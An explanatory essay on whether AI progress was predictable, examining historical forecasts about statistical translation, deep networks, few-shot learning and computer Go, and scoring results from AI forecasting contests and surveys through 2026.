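Forecasters also protect their reputations. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When a prediction failed, experts often said that they had been almost right, that they were wrong only about the timing, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. For example, some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power argued that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Such a defence can be true,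 because good forecasters are sometimes unlucky. But experts were much less inclined to say that a successful prediction had been almost wrong. If chance and near misses matter, experts should consider them as often when judging their successes as when judging their failures.

### Remembered hits and forgotten misses

Suppose someone finds a blog post dated 2018 that correctly predicts that a language model will learn arithmetic. Memory can't have distorted the prediction, but it might have been right by luck, so it doesn't prove that the ability was foreseeable.

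If 1,000 people each independently make a different long-shot prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right. The probability that none is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so at least one correct prediction is almost certain even if nobody has any skill. The ten or so who were right will remember it and may mention it in interviews, while the rest have no reason to bring up their predictions.

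We learn almost nothing from finding one hit in such a crowd, because we would expect to find one whether or not the forecasters knew anything. We need to count the misses too. If 100 of the 1,000 predictions had come true instead of ten, luck would be a very poor explanation. We would also have a better test if we picked a single forecaster before the event. Suppose someone who is guessing has a 1% chance of being right, and someone with real insight has a 10% chance. If the forecaster's one prediction succeeds, that success is ten times as probable if they had insight as if they were guessing.

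An outcome can therefore have been unpredictable even if someone recorded a correct forecast of it.

Vague predictions are easier to count as correct. A prediction that "language models will soon do real mathematics" could refer to three-digit sums, school exams or new proofs, and "soon" could mean one year or ten. Readers who already know what happened will match the prediction to it, and may not notice how many other outcomes would have matched just as well. A forecast that fits many possible events is likely to come true, for the same reason that *some* new ability is far more likely to appear than any particular one.

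Words for probability can also make a prediction hard to check. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. An invasion would have made the estimate look right, but when none happened, nobody could say it had been wrong.

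## What was said before the past surprises in machine learning

Dated documents don't depend on anyone's memory, and enough survive to reconstruct what people said before three of Steinhardt's four examples of emergence: learning from data, the rise of deep neural networks, and language models that pick up a task from a few examples. Probably nobody had asked about his fourth, the sudden late generalisation known as grokking, since its discoverers reportedly came across it after leaving some experiments running too long. Computer Go has a much richer record, because people had been asking for decades when a machine would beat the best players.

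### Translation by statistics

In 1949 the American mathematician Warren Weaver proposed in a memorandum that computers could translate between languages, partly by using statistics. He had heard of a mathematician who deciphered a message in Turkish, without knowing the language, using the letter frequencies of English. According to John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, the story convinced Weaver that all languages share statistical regularities that could help in translation. Hutchins (1999) adds that Weaver was also writing a book with Claude Shannon on information theory, which deals with such regularities.

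Nearly forty years later, researchers at IBM built a system of this kind. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988) presented it at a conference in Budapest, and described it more fully in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990). To translate a French sentence T, their program looks for the English sentence S that makes Pr(S) × Pr(T | S) as large as possible. It estimates Pr(S), the probability of S occurring in English, from English text. It estimates Pr(T | S), the probability that a translator would turn S into T, from pairs of translated sentences in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. The law requires parliament to keep these proceedings in both languages.

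In one experiment, the program started by treating every French word in its vocabulary of 9,000 as an equally likely translation of every English word. After processing 40,000 pairs of sentences, it gave "the" a 61% probability of being translated as "le". Its most probable translation of "hear" was "bravo", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

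Brown and colleagues wrote that researchers had quickly abandoned Weaver's suggestion and raised many theoretical objections to it. They thought the real obstacles had been weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text. By 1990 computers were about 100,000 times faster than in 1950, and the Canadian government could supply about 100 million words of English with matching French text. At six characters a word, the text in both languages would fill a little over a gigabyte. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, according to Steinhardt.

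This explanation is plausible, but it was made in hindsight by people whose own method had just started to work. Their paper also points to a third obstacle. Nobody had marked which English word matched which French word in the 40,000 pairs, so the program had to estimate the matches and the probabilities together. It used the EM algorithm, which statisticians had worked out in the 1970s. A fast computer and a large library might therefore not have been enough in 1960.

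In 1956 an author named King noted that people can guess about half the words of an unfamiliar sentence, and asked how machine translation could use this fact. Yorick Wilks (1993) quotes the passage to show that IBM's idea wasn't new, but remarks that King gave little answer and almost no experiments. Meanwhile, people who wrote grammatical rules by hand made bolder predictions. After organising a demonstration in 1954 that translated some Russian sentences, Léon Dostert expected useful machine translation in important fields within five years, or perhaps three. This didn't happen, and after a critical report in 1966 the American government cut most of its funding for machine translation.

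The researchers who dismissed statistical translation had considered the question and guessed wrong. Weaver was right about the method, though he also proposed others, such as searching for a universal language underlying all human ones. But he had no way to predict when statistical translation would work. That depended on how much text and computing power it required and how fast the supply of both would grow, and in 1949 nobody knew either. A forecaster in 1985 was in a much better position, because IBM had by then used similar statistics successfully in speech recognition.

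### Deep networks and hand-built vision systems

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network, one with many layers, in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per image. Their network missed the right label on 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry, which used visual features designed by hand. Within a few years most of the field had switched to deep networks.

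The general argument that slow computers were holding AI back was old by then. The roboticist Hans Moravec made it in a 1976 essay, and in 1998 he extrapolated the trend in computing power to predict that cheap machines would match the human brain's processing power in the 2020s. This forecast had a date and a method, but it concerned hardware. Vision researchers couldn't use it to work out which kind of program would benefit most, or how much computing that program would need before it overtook its rivals.

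In 2007, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun argued for deep networks specifically, saying that they can learn complicated functions that change abruptly. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) gave this as a reason for trying deep networks on Go.

Others were sceptical of neural networks. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some simple distinctions, and they expected networks with more layers to be no more fruitful. In 2012, months before the contest, LeCun withdrew a paper on a deep network from a leading computer vision conference and publicly complained about the reviewers' low scores. The sceptics had some reason for caution, because neural networks had disappointed people before. In 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early network, the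 perceptron, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence.

By January 2012, a forecaster had strong evidence that deep networks were about to improve on older methods. In 2011, researchers at Microsoft used one to cut the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% on a standard test of transcribing telephone calls. The same year, a deep network made fewer mistakes than human volunteers in a contest to recognise traffic signs. Over a million labelled photographs were available for training, and graphics chips had made it practical to train on them. Most vision researchers seem to have missed what they could have inferred from results in neighbouring fields.

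It is harder to credit the advocates with foresight, because they had been optimistic for so long. If someone had announced every year from 1987 to 2011 that deep networks would overtake other methods within five years, the last five of those 25 announcements would have been right, and readers in 2013 would probably have heard about those five. In their arguments, Moravec, Bengio and LeCun gave no probability that a deep network would win by a particular year, so we can't score them as we would a weather forecast.

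### Learning a task from a few examples

A language model does a task *few-shot* when it works from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. For instance, the prompt might contain three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth English sentence for the model to translate. GPT-3 was surprisingly good at this in 2020. Steinhardt cites its scores on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human translator's version. He reports that the score rose from about 5 to about 25 between models with roughly 100 million and 400 million parameters.

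He called this unexpected, but OpenAI had raised the possibility more than a year earlier. The GPT-2 paper of February 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, speculated that a large enough model would learn to do tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary text, because doing so would help it predict that text. OpenAI's researchers tested this on translation, summarising and answering questions. GPT-2 scored about 5 BLEU from English into French and 11.5 from French into English, which surprised them because they had removed non-English web pages from the training text. Larger models also scored higher on several tasks.

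Two earlier studies had come close to the question. In 2018 researchers at Salesforce presented ten language tasks, including translation, as questions for a single model to answer, but they trained the model on examples of all ten. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured how errors shrink as training data grows. In language modelling, translation, images and speech, the error followed a power law, the same kind of formula as a scaling law. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* credits them with noticing this first.

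Someone who read Hestness and colleagues in 2017 could have predicted that larger language models would get better at predicting text and that translation systems would improve with more translated sentences. Neither trend showed whether a model trained only to predict text would start to translate when prompted. Predicting that required knowing how a model's loss related to its translation score, and the first public data on this relationship came with GPT-2.

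The jump in BLEU depended on more than model size. The largest GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the GPT-3 model that scored 25, yet it translated much worse. The GPT-3 models were trained on far more foreign-language text (about 7% of their training words weren't English) and were given worked examples in the prompt. Steinhardt acknowledges that the size at which an ability appears can depend on the training data. A forecaster who extrapolated from GPT-2 by parameter count alone would have been too pessimistic, but might have done better knowing that OpenAI planned to leave foreign-language pages in the training data. OpenAI also trained no GPT-3 model between the two sizes, so the published curve doesn't show how sudden the rise was.

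Even someone who couldn't foresee the jump in translation ability could have learned about it with little computing power. The full GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on the same number of words as the smaller versions, so training a model with 400 million parameters took less than 1/400 of the computing power. Once OpenAI had tested that smaller model, it had good reason to expect the full version to translate.

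Most people had not asked about few-shot learning before it appeared. Nolfi's remark that no one had imagined such a wide range of abilities is a little too strong, since GPT-2's developers had imagined part of it. They got the direction right but gave no date, score or model size.

### Forecasts about computer Go

In October 2015 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none. Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes this as the first time a program had beaten a professional. The program later beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. David Fotland, who had written a Go program, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

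People had been guessing when a computer would beat humans at Go since at least the 1990s. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more (*To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*). Go offers about 200 choices at a typical turn, several times as many as chess, and nobody had found a simple way to judge who was ahead, whereas a chess program can get a rough idea by counting pieces.

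Feng-Hsiung Hsu (2007), the chief engineer of Deep Blue, disagreed with the pessimists. In *Cracking Go*, he predicted that someone could build a world-champion-level machine within ten years, using the same brute-force search that had worked for chess. He estimated that better chips would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue possible, and that it could save effort by discarding bad lines early and reusing its analysis of local battles. He was right about the date, since AlphaGo beat Lee within nine years and Ke within ten. But AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had and used neural networks to choose them, so its success is very weak evidence for Hsu's reasoning.

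The best-timed forecast was made in 2011 by the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who extrapolated the past progress of Go programs and predicted a superhuman one in four years. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, who recounts the forecast in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, puts its error at one year. The error could be anywhere from zero to two years, depending on whether the match against Fan, Lee or Ke counts as the point when Go programs became superhuman.

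Yamashita may have been partly lucky. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thinks that updating the calculation a year before AlphaGo's win would probably have given a later date. Extrapolating from other games can also give a later date. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the leading program at the end of 1997, Handtalk, won two of three games against Taiwanese trainee professionals who gave it a head start of 11 stones. In 2013 another program, Crazy Stone, beat a top professional with a head start of four stones. That is a gain of at least seven stones in about 15 years. At that rate, gaining the last four stones would have taken up to nine more years, until about 2022.

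Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in *Go-bot, go* (July 2014) that recent progress in computer Go had been slower, but that programs would "eventually" play as well as grandmasters. They expected this to come from refining Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many random games after it and counting the wins, and they didn't mention neural networks. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* the same year that a win without a handicap might take ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions.

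By December the evidence had changed. Clark and Storkey trained a network to predict the moves of expert players, and it beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in over 85% of games without looking ahead at all. They wrote that larger networks would probably do better and that the obvious next step was to combine such a network with tree search. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, published the same month, went further and measured what happened as the networks grew. (A filter is one of the pattern detectors in a layer.)

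| Network | Expert moves predicted correctly | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters each | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters each | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters each | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters each | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Maddison and colleagues' largest network predicted expert Go moves about as well as a strong amateur, and with tree search added, it beat the network alone in 87% of games. The combined program was still far from professional strength, and the network alone won only 11% of games against Pachi, one of the best Go programs, at a strong setting. Maddison and colleagues pointed out that deep networks had cut the error rate in image recognition from 15.3% to 7.0% in about two years, and they expected faster hardware to bring "considerably stronger programs". Two of them, David Silver and Aja Huang, were soon among AlphaGo's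 leading developers.

An outsider who read both papers had good reason to discount Coulom's forecast of ten years, which he had made before they appeared. But outsiders didn't know how much Google would spend. AlphaGo's largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more hardware than Brundage could find for any earlier Go program. He notes that AlphaGo on one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than its rivals, and that additional hardware alone took it from amateur to professional level. He extended the trend in AlphaGo's strength against hardware and gave it a very good chance of beating Lee, which it did, but he made this forecast only the day before the match.

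Many people had estimated when a computer would win at Go, and their estimates ranged from a few years to more than a century. Some were wrong but a few were close, so the win had been predicted. At most, Coulom and others missed what they could have foreseen from the trend and, in the year before the win, from the papers on neural networks.

### Breakthroughs that did not arrive

Studying only surprises makes experts look too cautious, because a list of breakthroughs leaves out the predictions that were too optimistic. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, and Hsu points out that it took four times as long. Hinton, whose group had won the image contest, had been right about deep networks when most of his colleagues were wrong, but that didn't make him reliable about dates. In 2016 he advised hospitals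 to stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. After five years, programs matched radiologists on some narrow tasks but couldn't do the whole job.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when someone would create general AI. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. The predictions contradicted one another considerably and closely resembled older ones that had already failed. A 20-year horizon is convenient for a forecaster because it is close enough to interest people and far enough away that few will check whether the forecast was right.

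Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced this finding to a mistake in how they built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed. The correction removes one piece of evidence that experts have no special knowledge of AI timelines, but it doesn't show that they have any. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five famous cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and found experts generally overconfident. They concluded that models do better than expert judgement. What happened with Yamashita and Coulom fits that conclusion, but it is only one comparison.

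The collection of predictions is biased in the opposite direction from a list of surprises. Nobody had created general AI by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and none could yet have come true. Finding out whether AI researchers expect too much or too little would require choosing the questions before knowing the answers.

### What old documents can establish

A dated document can prove that a forecast was made and show its wording. It can often show the forecaster's reasons too, which is how we know that Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method. It can also show what evidence was available, such as the table of network sizes and playing strength that anyone could read in December 2014.

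Failing to find a forecast is weak evidence that nobody made one, because people also make predictions in conversation, in company plans and in languages the searcher can't read. DeepMind's staff presumably had expectations about AlphaGo in the summer of 2015 but no reason to publish them. The lack of a published forecast is stronger evidence when more people had a reason to make one. Journalists regularly asked Go programmers when a machine would win, so if no optimistic forecast had survived, that would be some evidence that the field was pessimistic. By contrast, hardly anyone in 2018 had a reason to write down what BLEU score a language model would reach when prompted with three examples.

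Some of the evidence for past predictions comes from memory. Brundage reports that Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, told him in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. But Brundage published this in March 2016, after the win over Fan, and hindsight bias may have affected his memory. He also says that before the win, he and others wrote on Twitter that Coulom was too pessimistic. Those posts are better evidence because a reader can check their dates.

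The evidence also depends on whom the searcher chooses to quote. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and thought that claims of a distant date rested on cherry-picked opinions. A searcher can accurately quote Coulom to argue that AlphaGo shocked the experts, or Yamashita to argue that it was foreseeable, but neither quotation shows what a typical expert believed in 2014.

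Even a correct forecast known to have been made before the event may be luck, so to judge Yamashita's forecasting method we would need to see it applied to many other games and years, including the times it failed. A reader in 2015 who took the date from his trend line and the technique from Maddison and colleagues would have been right about both. But the same reader could have taken the date from Coulom and the technique from Hsu, and would have had to choose without knowing which forecasts would turn out to be correct.

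## Results of AI forecasting contests

Searching old documents turns up only the forecasts that people happened to publish. In a contest, everyone answers the same questions by the same deadline, and the organisers count wrong forecasts as well as right ones. Contests therefore produce *registered forecasts*, which have fixed wording, probabilities, a scoring rule and a verifiable date from before anyone knew the outcome. Most AI contests use questions about *benchmarks*, standard sets of problems on which developers compare their models.

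### The 2021 contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The 60 to 70 participants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH contains problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other two test vision. Something Something v2 uses short videos, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 uses pictures altered slightly to fool the program.

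Participants assigned probabilities to the possible scores. These probabilities gave a 90% interval for each question, a range that should contain the result with 90% probability.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

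The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt found even that forecast "wild". When his group released the dataset, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were bad, since the prizes came to only about $20 per person per question, the website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and the participants might have been more used to politics than to AI. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who published his own predictions, was further off on MATH than the crowd. He later said that even without the website's limit, the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score from Samotsvety,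 a group with a good track record that used software without such a limit. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. The Hypermind crowd had also expected faster progress than Steinhardt did, and he believed that the typical machine learning researcher expected even slower progress, though he had no registered forecasts from researchers to check this.

So the surprise was widely shared, and low prizes don't explain it. A better forecasting method may still have existed. One reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Forecasters who had checked how quickly scores rose on many new benchmarks might have given a large jump on MATH a reasonable probability. But the reader admitted to reasoning in hindsight, and one benchmark chosen afterwards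 isn't enough to establish a base rate.

Timing also made the miss look worse. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If Google had waited a day, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. Asking when a model would first pass 50% would have avoided this problem, because a one-day delay would have changed the answer by only one day.

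### Why misses are first of all evidence of poor calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time, so an occasional miss is normal. On four independent questions, such a forecaster has a 65.6% chance of no misses (0.9⁴), a 29.2% chance of exactly one (4 × 0.1 × 0.9³), and a 5.2% chance of two or more.

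If the forecasters were overconfident, and their 90% intervals contained the truth only 70% of the time, they would miss two or more out of four about 35% of the time. A result as bad as the one in 2022 is therefore almost seven times as likely from these overconfident forecasters as from calibrated ones.

A result outside a forecaster's interval shows that the interval was too narrow for what the forecaster knew, and is only indirect evidence about AI. Someone who has no idea how fast MATH scores will rise can still be calibrated by giving a wide interval. An interval from 7% to 65% would have contained the result and reflected how little the forecaster knew. If scores on a benchmark are hard to predict, well-calibrated forecasters will need wide intervals, and further study won't help narrow them. To learn that nobody could have given a better forecast, we would have to compare the forecasters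 with other people and methods that used the same information.

The 5% figure also assumes that the four questions were independent, and they weren't. MATH and MMLU both test language models, so one advance can raise both scores. In the extreme case where forecasters either miss both or get both right, the probability that calibrated forecasters miss two or more of the four questions is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1², or about 11%, roughly double the original figure. For the same reason, a contest with 20 questions about language models provides much less evidence than 20 independent questions would.

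### Forecasters with the same information

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) evaluates. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. On Hypermind, the MMLU result was again far outside the predicted distribution, even though people there could submit forecasts until mid-August and so had a month more information. In July 2022, Steinhardt had publicly called Hypermind's median of 72.5% too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

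Steinhardt and Metaculus made reasonable forecasts at about the same time, so the unpredictability of MMLU scores can't explain Hypermind's miss. But Steinhardt and Metaculus answered only two questions, and Minerva had just given forecasters reason to expect fast progress.

Steinhardt had also published his reasons, and they were approximately right, unlike the reasons behind Hsu's correct forecast about Go. He had listed several ways MATH scores might improve and thought that together they could easily add 14 points. The actual gain was 18. By his own rough estimate, most of it came from sources on his list, but he had forgotten that bigger models usually train on more text as well.

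Hypermind's original forecasts for the record score on MATH were 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. Models had passed both by June 2023, one and two years before the deadlines, so both forecasts were certain to be too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, had 169 people predict events related to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some were experts in these fields, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record in earlier contests. They also had to try to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these questions were about how well AI would do on tests. (QuALITY tests understanding of long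 passages.)

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 times, so the olympiad result alone doesn't prove that the superforecasters were wrong to consider it unlikely. The low probabilities they gave to all four outcomes are stronger evidence of error, though all four depend on progress in the same kind of model.

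The superforecasters may also have missed available information. Steinhardt notes that in the tournament's first stage, in about July 2022, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. He thinks the experts may have done better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a noisy measure of progress. Google's and OpenAI's models each solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. The olympiad usually has two hard problems. In 2025 it had only one, which was exceptionally hard, and the other five were no harder than problems AI systems had already solved. The models' main achievement was to write five proofs without gaps on a single attempt. Someone who had followed these systems until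 June 2025 would have found the medal much less surprising than someone forecasting in 2022. The low probabilities from 2022 are therefore evidence about forecasts made three years ahead.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individuals in both groups did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the formula that extended the trend.

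These results cover every subject in the tournament, so they don't show that a trend line would have predicted the surprises in AI. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula can score well on such questions and still miss the olympiad gold. The comparison does show that human forecasts are a weak benchmark for predictability, because simple extrapolation may predict what people miss.

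### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey on where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They were unusually confident about AI. Half expected that by 2030, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. About a third of those who answered each question also gave an 80% interval. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results:

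| Measure | Starting value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
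| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3%, so the share of intervals for that row may be out of date.)

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Combining the two groups gave 40%. If the survey had closed in mid-December, it would have looked like another failure to foresee progress in mathematics. The people who answered in January knew about o3, so they weren't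 necessarily better forecasters.

The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, and part of the error came from the survey. It gave the best existing score as 35%, because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to the correct starting score gives 72%, which would have halved the error. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Others thought the tasks were hard and didn't extrapolate the trend.

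Even so, 70% of the intervals for Cybench contained the result. Many respondents therefore made central guesses that were too low but had a roughly accurate sense of their own uncertainty, which the Hypermind crowd of 2021 lacked. Across the seven questions, an average of about 77% of the intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. This is encouraging, but all the intervals for a question are judged against the same result, so if Cybench had ended at 95%, a great many would have missed together.

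The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The starting figure was again out of date, since the three companies' annualised revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it from the correct starting figure to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a three-year panel called LEAP, which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. In late 2025 it asked for the best score a model would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of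 AI Research*. Because the question will resolve to the best score, the 2026 forecast was already at least 19 points too low around the start of that year.

The benchmark is very small, however. A commenter on the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Each problem counts for almost seven percentage points, so the experts in effect predicted that two problems would be solved, and five were. They underestimated progress, but the five-year gap between their forecast and the event makes their error look larger than it was.

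The panel's forecasts of general AI will take much longer to check. In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which the median expert expected general AI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Nobody knows whether people who accurately forecast benchmark results a year ahead are also better at forecasting such distant events. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks.

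### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, but they haven't shown the same tendency on every kind of question. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had resolved. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all 69 questions, he found no bias in either direction.

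Prieto did find signs of overconfidence. When the crowd was too optimistic, the true value fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, it should fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. The crowd's average score was better than if it had considered every permitted answer equally likely, but well below its average on other numerical questions. Prieto also checked whether the biggest misses were due to a paper that appeared just before the deadline, as happened with MATH, and none seemed to be.

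In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. For example, the median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasters were evidently not pessimistic about technology in general.

People who volunteer predictions about AI in public tend to expect too much. *2025 in AI predictions* checked a collection of these predictions for 2025 and found that most overestimated progress. One person gave a 60% probability that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics. Another predicted a score of 75% on a very hard exam, but the best model scored 37.2%. The collection was a convenience sample, and people who expect something dramatic soon are more likely to announce it. Its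 results therefore don't contradict those of the contests, which also include forecasts from people who expect little to happen.

Some forecasters have moved their own dates later. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Lifland co-wrote in April 2025, gave a rough median of 2028 for an AI that could do all the coding work of a leading company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. Later that year, Lifland's preferred settings for a new forecasting model gave May 2031 for a similar milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. His group reported in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its estimates had since moved slightly earlier. Neither milestone has been reached, so nobody can yet tell which date was closest.

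Measuring calibration requires probabilities as well as grades. The State of AI Report makes about ten predictions a year and grades them itself. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The predictions had no probabilities attached, so we can't tell whether they were long shots, for which a 48% success rate would be excellent, or near certainties, for which it would be poor.

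### Questions that contests cannot settle

A benchmark stops being useful for forecasting when scores approach the maximum. Suppose one person expects models to improve slightly and another expects them to become vastly better than people. If the best score is already 95%, both will predict between 95% and 100%, and the result won't show who was right. The forecasts will also look very accurate because there was little room for error.

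The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100% if some of its answers or tests are wrong. Forecasters were about seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified for 2025, which puzzled Epoch AI because it believed that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, so the median forecast of 88% may have been too high more because of faulty tests than because forecasters overestimated the models.

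The latest LEAP survey may face a similar difficulty. It asks about METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which tests AI models, said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If models improve well beyond that, METR will need harder tasks before anyone can score the forecasts.

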